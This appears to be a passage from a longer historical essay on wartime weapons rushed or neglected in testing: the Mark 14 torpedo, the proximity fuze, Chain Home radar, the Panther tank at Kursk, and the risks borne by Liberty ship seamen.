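The US Navy neglected the Mark 14 torpedo in peacetime, much as Wright neglected the B-29's engine. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the fleet's weapons, sent submarines to war with a torpedo that could fail even on a perfect shot, and fixing it took 21 months. The same Bureau oversaw the proximity fuze for anti-aircraft shells and ordered pilot production when barely half of the test fuzes worked. The fuze was a great success.

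The Mark 14 torpedo, which could run for 4,500 yards at 46 knots, carried the Mark 6 exploder. The exploder was designed to set off the warhead either when it sensed the magnetic disturbance around a steel ship as the torpedo passed underneath, or when the torpedo struck the hull. The depth control, the magnetic trigger and the contact trigger were all faulty. The torpedo ran too deep, which hid the failures of the magnetic trigger, and these two faults together hid the weakness of the contact trigger.

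### Ten feet too deep

Crews set the depth at which a torpedo should run, and a mechanism inside held it there by measuring water pressure. Pressure rises with depth, but it also changes where water flows past a moving body. At the nose, the flow adds as much pressure as an extra depth of

h = v² / 2g,

where v is the torpedo's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Milford, in a history of American torpedoes, puts this at 88 feet for a speed of 45 knots. Along most of the body the pressure is slightly lower than in still water, and at the tail it can be much lower. The Mark 14 measured pressure near its tail, so the reading was too low, and the mechanism steered the torpedo deeper until the reading matched the setting. At 46 knots, an error of only a ninth of h would make a torpedo run ten feet too deep. Warheads that weighed more than the practice heads added to the problem.

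The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked running depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's own depth control, measured water pressure. Both readings were too low by almost the same amount, so they matched. The error arose only when the torpedo was moving, so lowering the recorder into still water would not have exposed it. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, a more direct measurement, but when the results differed, the staff believed the recorder, according to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went.

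The Navy had a warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes that destroyers fired in an exercise off California malfunctioned. Many surfaced covered in mud from the bottom, 90 feet down, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested a depth error of four feet, but the Bureau did not notify the whole submarine force until the end of April 1942. On 20 June Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired at fishing nets. They ran about 11 feet too deep on average. The Bureau criticised his methods and acknowledged a ten-foot error on 1 August, only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. By the time of Lockwood's test, Pacific submarines had already fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017).

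### Exploding too early

The magnetic trigger was designed to set off an explosion beneath a ship, where it could break the keel and side armour gave no protection. But the magnetic disturbance around a ship varies with latitude, so the trigger worked best where the Earth's field points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport, and less well near the equator, where many American submarines fought.

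Newport tested the trigger with live warheads in 1926, by firing two torpedoes at an old submarine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first passed underneath without exploding and the second broke the submarine in two, though the Bureau's history credits the first shot with the sinking. With one success in two attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. Yet the Navy made no other destructive tests of the trigger before the war.

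Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set torpedoes to run ten feet below the target's keel. Because of the hidden depth error, they ran twenty feet below it, too far for the magnetic trigger to work reliably. Its failures at that distance therefore did not show that it was defective. Sometimes the faults cancelled out, when a torpedo meant to strike a ship's side ran underneath and the magnetic trigger set it off.

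Once crews corrected the depth, more torpedoes entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit. Submariners believed that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range and lightly damaged one of them. By Cox's account, seven of the torpedoes would have hit if they had not exploded too soon.

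Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic trigger on 24 June 1943, though the Bureau's history dates the order a month later. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the trigger and now commanded submarines in Australia, kept using it until at least December.

### Duds on a perfect shot

Torpedoes now had to strike the hull to explode, and many that struck it were duds. The firing pin moved vertically, at right angles to the torpedo's path. The Navy had used the same arrangement successfully in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. The force of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so at 46 knots it was almost twice as great, enough to bend the guides that held the pin. The pin then jammed or struck too weakly. Glancing blows were gentler, so most duds were well-aimed torpedoes that hit the ship squarely.

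On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* attacked the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a Japanese tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Two of its first four torpedoes hit and exploded, stopping the ship. Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit then fired repeatedly at the motionless tanker, recording hits with "no apparent effect", according to the Submarine Force Museum. He fired 15 torpedoes in all and kept one for the base to examine. ibiblio gives 12 claimed hits, and Pacific Wrecks (1943), a chronology of the Pacific war, gives 13. Only the first two exploded. The Japanese towed the tanker to their base at Truk and used it to store oil.

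If each hit had had an even chance of exploding, ten duds in a row would have happened in only about one in a thousand such attacks. These torpedoes shared a flaw, and Daspit's careful aim at a stationary target exposed it each time. The two that worked had struck at an angle. Within a month the submarine *Haddock* hit another tanker twice, then fired 11 more torpedoes at it without an explosion.

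Lockwood, by then in charge of the Pacific Fleet's submarines at Pearl Harbor, had three torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii on 31 August. The third was a dud. A diver attached a line to the live warhead, and the crew raised it, took it apart and found the damaged mechanism. The submariners also dropped warheads filled with inert material onto steel plates, which confirmed that square impacts were the most likely to cause failure. Workshops at Pearl Harbor then made lighter firing-pin parts from aluminium alloy, which put less strain on the guides. The Bureau had found the same fault by firing torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay, and it combined the lighter pin with a stronger spring. The exploder was reliable by October 1943.

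### Saving money rather than time

The exploder project began in 1922, so the Navy had almost two decades to find the faults. It avoided live tests mainly because a torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and because targets were scarce. Destroying 20 torpedoes would have cost $200,000, or about 0.06 per cent of the Navy's average annual budget between 1923 and 1934. Skipping live tests was a false trade-off because it saved hardly any time.

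Many of the necessary tests did not require a live warhead. A net can measure the depth of a recoverable practice torpedo, and an inert warhead can show whether a firing pin survives an impact. Fleet exercises could have tested the magnetic trigger many times, since the torpedoes were already passing under ships, but the Bureau kept the trigger secret from the fleet until 1941. Japan, by contrast, carried out extensive live firings against target ships, and its torpedoes were reliable.

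The comparison was even more lopsided in wartime. The 13 torpedoes the *Tinosa* fired without an explosion were worth about $130,000, more than four times as much as the three Lockwood used at the cliff. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, wrote to Newport in 1943 that much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even on peacetime funds. He ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests in conditions as close as possible to battle.

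*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a Montana State University thesis, is more forgiving. It treats failures as normal in such a complex weapon and the Bureau's denial of them as inevitable. German torpedoes had nearly the same three faults, which supports the first point. But if failures are normal, there is more reason to test. There had also been well-documented reports of German and British torpedoes running deep in the First World War.

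The Bureau was mistaken, but it had some grounds for doubting the complaints. In mid-1943 it received a fleet report of only nine contact-trigger failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. Poor aim was also a plausible explanation, because some captains reported hits with over 60 per cent of their shots and others with under 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same waters. A few controlled firings would have settled the question far better than more combat reports. Instead, the Navy removed some submarine captains for poor results that faulty torpedoes had helped to cause.

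No one knows how many ships escaped because of these faults, since a dud or a deep-running torpedo often looked like a miss. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that submarines made 45 attacks during the defence of Luzon, in the first weeks of the war, firing at least 96 torpedoes and sinking three ships. Cautious tactics and bad aim probably explain some of that failure.

American submarines sank about 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping between December 1941 and August 1943. If the faults prevented one sinking in four, sound torpedoes would have sunk about 470,000 tons more. If they prevented one in two, sound torpedoes would have sunk another 1.4 million tons. According to the Bureau's history, submarine torpedoes sank 5 million tons over the whole war, which implies that the monthly rate more than doubled after the repairs. But the Navy also had more submarines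 and more experienced crews by then, so only part of the increase came from better torpedoes.

### A radio inside a shell

Anti-aircraft gunners already had a clockwork fuze that worked, but someone had to estimate when the shell would reach the aircraft and set the fuze before firing. A small mistake in the range or a delay in loading made the shell burst in the wrong place.

The proximity fuze removed the need to set a time. It transmitted radio waves continuously, and an aircraft reflected some of them back. Because the shell was closing on the aircraft, the returning waves moved in and out of step with the outgoing ones and produced a ripple in the signal. The ripple grew as the shell approached. At about 70 feet it was strong enough to trip an electronic switch, which released a stored electrical charge and set off the shell.

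The fuze had to fit into a space the size of a pint milk bottle. When fired, the shell accelerated at 20,000 times the force of gravity, then spun almost 500 times a second. Porter recalls that most people thought mass-producing such a fuze for guns was a "pipe dream" and a waste of time. The physicist Merle Tuve, who led the research from August 1940, would not accept this without checking.

Tuve's group tested parts long before it had a complete fuze. Its engineers spun glass radio tubes in centrifuges, dropped them on concrete and shot them from a homemade gun. They also fired shells straight up so they could recover them and see what had broken. When a tube failed, its makers strengthened it and tried again. This rapid reliability growth depended on breaking many cheap parts.

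### Starting production at 52 per cent

On 29 January 1942 the Navy fired fuzes from a pilot assembly line in standard five-inch shells. After a five-mile flight, 52 per cent went off as they neared the water, according to ibiblio's *VT Fuzes*, another chapter of the Bureau's history. *The Proximity Fuze* (Howeth, 1963) gives the same figure but relies on that history, so it is not independent confirmation. The Bureau had set its acceptance standard at 50 per cent, very low for ammunition, because it judged that a fuze that worked only half the time would still be far better than a timer. It told the Crosley Corporation to start pilot production at once.

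This was a gamble, because the test did not show that the fuze would respond to an aircraft, a much smaller target than the sea. The Bureau committed more than $50 million before it first tested the fuze against a real target, a light aircraft hanging from a balloon, in April 1942. But if the fuze had failed, the Navy would have lost money and factory capacity, and ships would still have had their old shells. The possible gain was clear after Japanese aircraft sank two large British warships in December 1941.

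The fuzes were only about half reliable when production was ordered, but they were tested further before they were used in battle. Some months after the order, a batch of factory-made fuzes scored 70 per cent in another test. The cruiser *Cleveland* then held trials in August that were planned to last several days. On the first day it shot down all three of the available radio-controlled aircraft with four proximity bursts. Full production followed. The first 5,000 shells left for the Pacific in November, and the cruiser *Helena* used them to shoot down a Japanese bomber on 5 January 1943. If the Bureau had waited for the *Cleveland* trials before building a production line, the fuze might have entered combat about half a year later.

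Testing continued after production began. The factories made about 500 fuzes a day in October 1942, and the Navy flew a tenth of them across the country for test firing, according to *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962). At the early price of $732 each, the 50 test fuzes cost at most $36,600 a day, less than the price of four torpedoes. By 1945 the price of a fuze had fallen to $18.

Concurrency did cause waste. One company made two million radio tubes that the programme then set aside because their quality was poor and the fuzes performed unevenly. Of the five firms that tried to mass-produce the tubes, only Sylvania made good ones in the quantities needed.

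### Why a shell could fail half the time

Combat figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the fuze could have been and still been worth using. In 1943 the Navy fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed five-inch shells, and the proximity-fuzed shells received credit for 51 per cent of the aircraft shot down. Per shell, they were

(0.51 / 9,100) ÷ (0.49 / 27,200) ≈ 3.1

times as effective. If 70 per cent of them worked, a fuze that worked only half the time would have been about 2.2 times as effective as a timer. The break-even failure rate was then about 77 per cent. Ships with the new fuzes may have had better crews or radar, but that advantage would have to be very large to reverse the result.

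The fuze also did well against German V-1 flying bombs in 1944. During the last month of the main attack on London, British and American gunners increased the share of engaged bombs they destroyed from 24 to 79 per cent. A growing share of their shells had proximity fuzes over those weeks, although practice and better radar helped too.

The magnetic exploder offered a much smaller advantage. The Navy designed it to get past the armour and other protection of battleships, but by 1942 submarines were mostly hunting merchant ships. Matthews argues that an ordinary contact exploder was enough for these. If an explosion under the keel were worth 1.2 contact hits, the magnetic trigger would have had to work at least 83 per cent as often as a good contact trigger to be worth having.

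A ship could also make up for bad shells by firing more. If half of 20 shells fail, ten still work, provided the failures are scattered, as they are when individual tubes break. A submarine might fire only a few torpedoes before its target escaped or an escort arrived. When the failures came from a common flaw, as on the *Tinosa*, even firing many torpedoes did not help.

A torpedo that failed could also endanger the submarine. Early explosions and duds alerted the enemy to the submarine's presence, often after the crew had taken great risks to get into position. Some torpedoes turned in a circle. Cox knows of no American submarine sunk by a circling Mark 14, but a newer Mark 18 circled back and sank the *Tang* in October 1944.

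The fuze's developers accepted duds because a dud only wasted a shell, but they did not apply their 50 per cent standard to failures that could kill the gun crew. They allowed no more than one shell in a million to explode at the muzzle, and the programme spent heavily on preventing such explosions. Safety switches kept the fuze from firing until the shell was clear of the ship.

The fuze's engineers also learned of failures much sooner. On a test range they could see at once whether a shell had burst, and they could trace a bad batch to a factory that was still making fuzes. Submariners had to guess what a torpedo had done from a periscope view or a sound in the water. They might not report to their base for weeks, and the Bureau could still blame the crew when they did.

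## Why did early radar repay haste when the Panther tank did not?

Gunners could make up for dud proximity fuzes by firing more shells. Chain Home, the radar network that Britain began building before the war, also depended on people and equipment to make up for its faults. The German Panther tank had much less of that support when it first fought at Kursk, in the Soviet Union, in July 1943.

### How Chain Home worked

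A Chain Home station sent out 25 short pulses of radio waves a second from aerials strung between steel towers 360 feet high. An aircraft reflected a tiny part of each pulse back to receivers on separate wooden towers. Radio waves travel at a known speed, c, so an echo that returned after time t came from a distance of

r = ct / 2.

An echo from 100 miles away took about a thousandth of a second and appeared as a blip on a screen marked in miles. To find the aircraft's direction, the operator turned a dial until the blip disappeared, then read off the angle. The operator did the same with another set of aerials to estimate height, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*.

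Chain Home was crude even for its day. It used wavelengths of 10 to 13.5 metres, according to Battle of Britain 1940's *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations*. Waves that long need enormous aerials to form a narrow beam, so the fixed masts transmitted over a wide area of sea instead. Range was usually accurate to about a kilometre, but bearing could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees, which at 60 miles put an aircraft almost 13 miles from its true position. Low-flying aircraft could escape detection, and because the stations faced out to sea, they could not track bombers that had crossed the coast.

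The radar designers chose existing commercial radio technology because they had no time to develop anything new. Arnold Wilkins, who did many of the early calculations, first proposed a wavelength of 50 metres because he expected a bomber's wings to reflect it especially well. Interference from broadcasters forced the team to use shorter waves, which worked just as well.

### "Third best"

Robert Watson-Watt, the physicist who led the work, summed up his approach as "Give them the third best to go on with", adding that the second best comes too late and the best never comes. In his 1959 memoir, which is Glueckstein's (2022) source for the rule, he admitted that he followed it unconsciously at first.

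The rule of accepting the third best is incomplete, because the third best may be useless. It could also have been used to argue for sending the Panther to Kursk. With radar, the government had evidence that the third best was good enough. In June 1935 an experimental set on the Suffolk coast detected a flying boat 17 miles away. Its range reached 40 miles by September and more than 100 by early 1936. The alternative was acoustic mirrors, which collected the sound of aircraft engines. After a decade of development, they usually had a range of only five miles. Against a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour, that gave 90 seconds' warning, while radar could give half an hour.

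Waiting for better radar would have meant having none when Germany attacked in the summer of 1940. Radar that could guide fighters over land did not come into use until late that year, according to Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*, a review of Louis Brown's history of wartime radar. In 1935 nobody knew when Germany would attack, but it was rearming and Britain's defences were plainly inadequate. In exercises in 1934, 70 per cent of the bombers got through even though the defenders had been told when and where they would come.

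Even third-best equipment arrived late. The Air Ministry ordered the first five stations in December 1935 and wanted them working by August 1936, but they became operational two years late. Watson-Watt complained to Churchill in June 1936 that the ministry was trying to speed up its normal procedures when it needed special ones. He also objected that other parts of the air defences had never faced a realistic test, so although he accepted imperfect equipment, he still wanted trials.

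### Practising before the radar was ready

The Royal Air Force began learning to use radar before it had the stations. In August 1936 fighters from Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, started trying to intercept friendly bombers while controllers on the ground directed them. Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, wanted to know how quickly the fighters could intercept a bomber if controllers learned its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast.

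These trials used no radar until at least April 1937, according to Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. At first the bombers flew straight, on courses the controllers already knew, and fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could turn at will, some escaped. By April 1937 controllers were bringing fighters within three miles of the bombers in 85 per cent of twenty trials, although the bombers were changing height, speed and course.

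The first attempt to direct fighters with the working radar at Bawdsey, in Suffolk, went badly. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, could hear bombers passing overhead while the controllers were still trying to direct fighters towards them. The radar had detected the bombers, but the pilots were receiving too many reports, some of them contradictory.

Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey in 1937 to work on the reporting problem. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the group worked with the RAF to develop the filter room, where staff compared reports from several stations before passing them on. Comparing reports also reduced the effect of poor bearings, because if two stations measured an aircraft's range accurately, staff could draw an arc for each on a map and find the aircraft where the arcs crossed.

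Other trials exposed a gap in coverage at low altitude. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, engineers filled it by adapting a set they had developed for the army's coastal defences. This became Chain Home Low, which had a rotating aerial and a wavelength of 1.5 metres, and could detect aircraft flying at 500 feet. The RAF added it in 1939 without having to replace the original stations.

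The Munich crisis of September 1938 added urgency. The main filter room moved to Fighter Command's headquarters and took control on 8 November. The Air Ministry set a deadline of 1 April 1939 for completing the chain. Campbell, whose father Sholto Douglas chaired the meeting that set the deadline, argues that historians have given Dowding too much credit for the system.

### What radar contributed in 1940

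Britain had 21 working Chain Home stations when war broke out in September 1939. By July 1940 it had 22, along with 30 Chain Home Low stations. That summer the RAF extended the chain and its observer posts westwards, according to ibiblio.

Stations telephoned their readings to the filter room, where staff cleaned them up and sent them to the operations rooms. Controllers there moved markers across map tables and directed the fighters by radio. Once a raid crossed the coast, Observer Corps volunteers tracked it with binoculars and reported by telephone.

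Radar information was still rough. Dowding (1946) admitted in *The Battle of Britain*, a despatch written in 1941 and published in The Gazette, that radar estimates of aircraft numbers were "sometimes in error by three or four hundred per cent". Errors in height occasionally put pilots in danger. But controllers did not need an exact count to get fighters into the air in time, and the warning meant pilots did not have to fly continuous patrols.

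Some of the remaining faults had little to do with the design. *Making vision into power* (2008), a Cranfield University thesis, found that important radars on the south coast performed below their potential "for trivial reasons". Those faults could have been fixed without waiting for better radar.

Historians disagree about how much radar contributed to victory in the Battle of Britain. According to the Physics World review, Brown's book makes it clear that the Allies would have lost the battle without it. Adolf Galland, a German fighter general, also thought radar and fighter control had given Britain an "extraordinary advantage" from the start. Churchill wrote that the battle was fought "by eye and ear", though he acknowledged that radar gave warning of raids approaching the coast. The RAF Museum asks whether the victory owed more to Hermann Göring, the German air force commander, who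 failed to see how important the radar stations were and doubted the point of continuing to attack them.

How much the air battle did to prevent an invasion is also uncertain. RUSI's *The Battle of Britain Debate* notes that historians have long disputed the idea that fighter pilots prevented one alone, and some give the Royal Navy the main role. But using Chain Home early was justified even if it did not save Britain by itself, because half an hour's warning during the battle was clearly worth more than a better system that would have arrived too late.

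### Why the Panther broke down

Germany developed the Panther after its troops met the Soviet T-34 tank in 1941. According to Womack's *Testing and Fielding of the Panther Tank and Lessons for Force XXI* (1997), what mattered most to the committee that chose the design in May 1942 was the ability to start mass production by December. Meanwhile, the tank grew from a planned 35 tonnes to about 45, partly because Hitler wanted thicker armour.

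The extra weight overloaded the final drive, the gears that carry power from the transmission to the tracks. Designers had wanted a stronger type of gearing, but Germany was short of the machine tools to make it, so factories used simpler gears that carried higher loads and broke more easily.

The Panther's engine was also unreliable. Builders had sealed the engine compartment so that the tank could cross rivers, which left the engine poorly ventilated and prone to overheating. Fuel leaked from pumps and connections, collected on the floor and caught fire. Gaskets also blew, and bearings failed.

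Heinz Guderian, inspector general of Germany's armoured troops, visited the two Panther battalions between 1 and 15 June 1943 and found serious faults in the engine and final drive. The army had accepted only 65 of about 200 tanks as technically sound. Guderian warned against using them too soon but did not persuade Hitler, who had already sent the first few Tiger tanks into battle near Leningrad in 1942, with heavy losses.

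The faults also kept the crews from training. Fumes filled the turret when the crews fired with the hatches closed, which limited gunnery practice, and some of the men had to help rebuild the tanks. The battalions reached their assembly area in Russia on 3 July, two days before the battle. The diary of the corps they joined recorded that they had not trained as complete battalions or tested their radios. They could not test the radios there either, because the front was too close.

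### Breakdowns, mines and gunfire at Kursk

Two Panthers burned out from engine fires as they came off the trains. On 5 July, 184 of the 200 were working. The number fell to 166 the next day, 40 on 7 July and ten on 10 July, before repairs raised it to 43 by 13 July. In *Germany's Panther Tank*, the historian Thomas Jentz traced the tanks' condition through German records. The Dupuy Institute's *Appendix II* (2021), a study of losses to mines, dates the figure of 40 to the evening of 6 July. The difference may only reflect when the count was taken.

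These figures do not show how many tanks broke down, because the Panthers also drove into minefields and came under heavy fire. A regimental report, which Guderian used in his own, describes the regiment's state on the evening of 10 July.

| Condition | Panthers |
|---|---:|
| Working at the front | 10 |
| Destroyed after enemy hits | 23 |
| Destroyed by fire on the way to the front | 2 |
| Under repair after hits or mine damage | 56 |
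| Under repair after mechanical breakdown | 44 |
| Repaired or awaiting recovery, cause not recorded | 65 |

Of the 190 Panthers out of action, 125 had a recorded cause, and 46 of those (37 per cent) had broken down or caught fire on the march. Mechanical trouble could therefore account for anywhere from 24 per cent of the 190, if none of the other 65 had broken down, to 58 per cent, if all of them had. The popular belief that it put most of the Panthers out of action is possible but unproven.

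A quartermaster's report for the same date differs sharply, listing only 76 losses and attributing 54 of them to mechanical failure. The Dupuy Institute thinks this report is incomplete and trusts the regiment's more. But Guderian had reason to defend the tank, since he was responsible for Germany's armoured forces, and Womack notes that some writers suspect him of trying to save face.

Gunfire and breakdowns must have caused most of the early Panther losses. The Dupuy Institute estimates that mines disabled at most 38 of the roughly 160 Panthers that went out of action on the first two days.

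Most of the damaged tanks could be repaired. The Dupuy Institute's *German Damaged versus Destroyed Tanks at Kursk* (2018) counts 42 Panthers destroyed in July and 188 damaged, a total higher than the original 200 because some were damaged more than once. Hitler called off the offensive on 13 July, so a tank that spent a week of it under repair missed most of the battle. In a long campaign, a week in a workshop might have been a modest loss.

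The Panthers that kept working were formidable. The regiment claimed to have destroyed 263 Soviet tanks, some from more than a mile away. Crews often overcount their kills in battle, but the gun and frontal armour were clearly good.

### Paying for delay and defects

Germany had planned the Kursk offensive for April. Hitler postponed it several times, partly to wait for more Panthers, though Womack says Hitler also needed time to move units into position.

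The Soviets used the time to strengthen their defences. Spies had given them the outline of the plan in early April, and they decided to let the Germans attack first and wear themselves out. By July they had more than 20,000 guns and mortars in place and an average of 2,400 anti-tank mines per square mile. They had laid some of those mines in early spring, so an earlier attack would also have met strong defences, but the Soviets would have had less time to prepare.

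The Panthers were too small a part of the German force to justify waiting for them. Germany attacked with 1,855 tanks and 533 self-propelled guns (Ramos, 1995, *Analysis and Significance of the Battle of Kursk in July 1943*), and the 200 Panthers made up about 8 per cent of that total. Even if every Panther had worked, the delay would have helped Germany only if they added more to the attack than the Soviets gained by using the time to prepare for all of it.

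The pause did help some German units. General Lingenthal, who fought at Kursk, recalled that his unit spent three months repairing its old tanks and training replacements. Mechanics knew those tanks well and could use the time to make them reliable. The Panther needed design changes and long trials with ordinary crews, and two or three months of delay provided neither. Guderian conceded in his report after the battle that "lengthy troop trials have still not been accomplished".

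Hitler could have attacked earlier without the Panthers, avoiding the part of the delay that was due to them, or attacked in July and kept them out of the battle. The armed forces high command, which ran the war outside Russia, preferred to stay on the defensive in the east altogether and send troops west to meet an Allied landing. Hitler wanted a victory to reassure Germany's allies, and the army command wanted to disrupt a Soviet summer offensive, but neither aim required using the Panthers before they were ready.

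### Production and first use

Ordering the Panther early is easier to defend than sending it to Kursk. German factories built about 6,000 Panthers. Engineers improved the engine's seals and bearings in the autumn of 1943, and in March 1944 Guderian reported that they had fixed almost all the faults, although units still complained about the final drive. That September, 522 of the 728 Panthers on the Eastern Front (72 per cent) were working. The Germans could have started production when they did and kept the first tanks for training and trials, much as the US Navy tested proximity fuzes while factories were making them.

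Britain could not choose when Germany would attack, but it had almost two years to practise with its first radar stations before the Battle of Britain. Germany chose the date of its attack at Kursk but gave the Panther crews only two days near the front. It also made an important attack depend on the Panthers. When more than 36 became stuck in a minefield near Cherkasskoye, the infantry waiting for their support attacked without it and fell back with heavy casualties. By contrast, when operators at a British radar station misjudged a raid, another station or an observer could often correct the mistake.

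Radar worked less well where that backup was missing. By day, observers could follow bombers inland well enough, but at night their methods were "wholly inadequate", according to Marconi Radar History's *Military Early Days*. The RAF put radar in its night fighters, but the fighters also needed accurate guidance from the ground to get close enough to use it. *Making vision into power* found that they lacked this guidance, along with well-trained crews, test equipment and maintenance staff. The Beaufighter, a new night fighter fitted with radar, first shot down a bomber in November 1940, but night defence did not become effective until early 1941, after months of raids on British cities.

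## Who bore the risk, and was that fair?

A government can be right that it will gain from using unreliable equipment and still treat the people who rely on it unfairly. Building Liberty ships quickly benefited the whole Allied war effort, but the crews bore the danger from weak hulls.

### Civilians in a war zone

Merchant seamen were civilians employed by private companies, which ran their ships for the War Shipping Administration, a federal agency. According to Korean War Educator's *Merchant Marine*, a web history, one in 26 American merchant seamen died in the Second World War, more than 9,000 in all, which implies that at least 234,000 served. Even if all 26 people killed in hull fractures were American seamen, fractures caused fewer than three in every thousand of the seamen's deaths and killed about one seaman in 9,000.

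Some crews faced more risk than others. More than 60 per cent of the fracture incidents that the Truman Committee counted happened between December and March, and the more serious ones were concentrated in cold waters. Seamen could not always avoid those waters. Arthur Ward, a quartermaster who sailed from New York in April 1944, had signed on for a voyage to any port in the world that the captain chose, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington recorded in *Ward v. United States* (1946).

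Seamen who signed on in 1942 also had little chance of knowing about the cracks, which attracted little public attention until the *Schenectady* broke in January 1943. Newspapers then reported several more cases.

Some of the official reassurance was wrong. J. Lyell Wilson, assistant chief surveyor of the American Bureau of Shipping, told the Truman Committee that locked-in stresses would fade as a ship worked at sea, and that a ship should be better after a fracture and repair than before. The Board of Investigation later ruled out these stresses as a material cause of the fractures.

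Some experienced seamen trusted the ships. Walter Brunnick, captain of the *Henry Ward Beecher*, met a storm off Madagascar that was the worst of his 45 years at sea, and his ship showed no structural damage when it later went into dry dock. But one undamaged ship was weak evidence about the rest of the fleet.

A seaman could decline to sign on for another voyage, but if he was of draft age, the army might then conscript him. Leaving was harder once he had signed. In *Miller v. United States*, a 1943 case, a seaman left the *Antigua* shortly before it entered the Pacific war zone, and the captain withheld his wages. Other men had already left by pretending to need medical care, so the court thought the captain had reasonable cause to withhold them. But this man really was ill, and the court did not consider him a deserter.

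Military authorities sometimes treated seamen as if they were servicemen. A military tribunal convicted one civilian seaman of an offence aboard a merchant ship in the South Pacific, and he challenged the conviction in *Hammond v. Squier* (1943). The Seafarers Log, a union newspaper, protested when the Army claimed the right to court-martial another seaman on the grounds that his ship carried military supplies.

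Yet seamen did not receive servicemen's benefits. When President Roosevelt signed the GI Bill for veterans in June 1944, he said he hoped Congress would soon provide "similar opportunities" for the merchant marine, according to *Merchant Seamen's War Service Act (1945 and 1947)*. After the fighting ended, the War Shipping Administration warned 18- and 19-year-old seamen that they would not qualify for benefits under a pending bill if they left early. Congress never passed the bill, as *Truth About Salaries, the Draft, Unloading Ships, and Court Martials* notes.

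Three former seamen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, eventually sued. In *Schumacher v. Aldridge* (1987), more than forty years after the war ended, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Secretary of the Air Force had abused his discretion by refusing to recognise seamen's wartime work as active military service. Prompt compensation would have returned some of the benefit to the people who took the risk, though it would not have made the ships safer.

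### Soldiers, patients and prisoners

In 1944 the Truman Committee advised against using Liberty ships as troopships or hospital ships except in a "very great emergency". Even then, it wanted yards to strengthen the ships first and the Navy to provide adequate convoys. By that time yards had converted 22 for troops and were working on four more, along with six hospital ships. The Navy had taken another 15, six of which were already carrying troops and cargo in limited service.

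The planners knew these conversions involved some risk and meant to use the ships where there was little enemy activity. The committee credited the conversion policy with getting more than 800,000 troops overseas who would otherwise not have reached the front. The committee knew of no deaths caused by using the converted ships.

The advice made sense even if a seaman's life was worth as much as a soldier's. Suppose an ordinary Liberty ship carries 60 people and a converted one carries 560. If both are equally likely to break up, and the same share of those aboard die, strengthening the converted ship can be expected to save more than nine times as many lives for the same steel and time in dock. Hospital ships also carry people who may be unable to reach a lifeboat.

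But numbers do not fully explain the advice, because it did not mention prisoners of war. Yards had fitted out 235 Liberty ships to carry 300 to 500 prisoners each, many more than they had converted for troops. Many prisoners travelled from Africa to the United States, and Liberty ships usually made the return voyage in ballast, when the committee thought rough weather strained them most. The omission suggests that the committee cared more about American soldiers and patients than about prisoners. But it may have been an oversight, since witnesses at the hearings had talked about troopships and hospital ships.

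Seamen could object to the advice on other grounds. A soldier might cross the ocean only twice, to the war and back, while a seaman crossed it repeatedly. Even if each voyage was equally dangerous for both, the seaman ran a much higher risk over the whole war. Strengthening troopships first would save the most lives, but the men most exposed to danger would wait longest. Putting troopships first was defensible while yards could strengthen only a few ships at a time, but it was no reason to leave the cargo ships as they were.

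### Risks that nobody had agreed to

The American Bureau of Shipping's 1942 letter told inspectors to put early completion ahead of full durability, but it did not allow anyone to fake the work. Thompson describes cases of fraud that C. E. Wilson found on his tour of the yards in 1943. Some welders laid unused electrodes and lumps of iron in the grooves between plates and covered them with a thin weld. This was much faster than filling the joint properly, so it helped them earn bonuses, but it seriously weakened the joint.

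In April 1943 Wilson testified as an expert at the Baltimore trial of one of nine welders accused of this. The court convicted the welder, who was a minor, and sent him to a reformatory for 18 months. At the Calship yard in Los Angeles, some unskilled welders had skilled friends or relatives take their qualifying tests, and others handed in test plates that someone else had made.

Similar frauds came to light elsewhere. In 1943 the Truman Committee reported that staff at a Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation mill near Pittsburgh had faked steel plate inspections by recording false test results. That year Senate investigators also reported that Curtiss-Wright's aircraft engine plant at Lockland, Ohio, had used falsified tests to get defective material past inspection, and that senior Army inspectors had failed to stop it.

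It is unclear how many hull fractures were due to fraud. Faked steel tests probably caused few, because most of the brittle plates would have passed honest tests too. Wilson also caught welders at the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore trying to run two electrodes in machines designed for one, but that yard had one of the lowest cracking rates in the programme.

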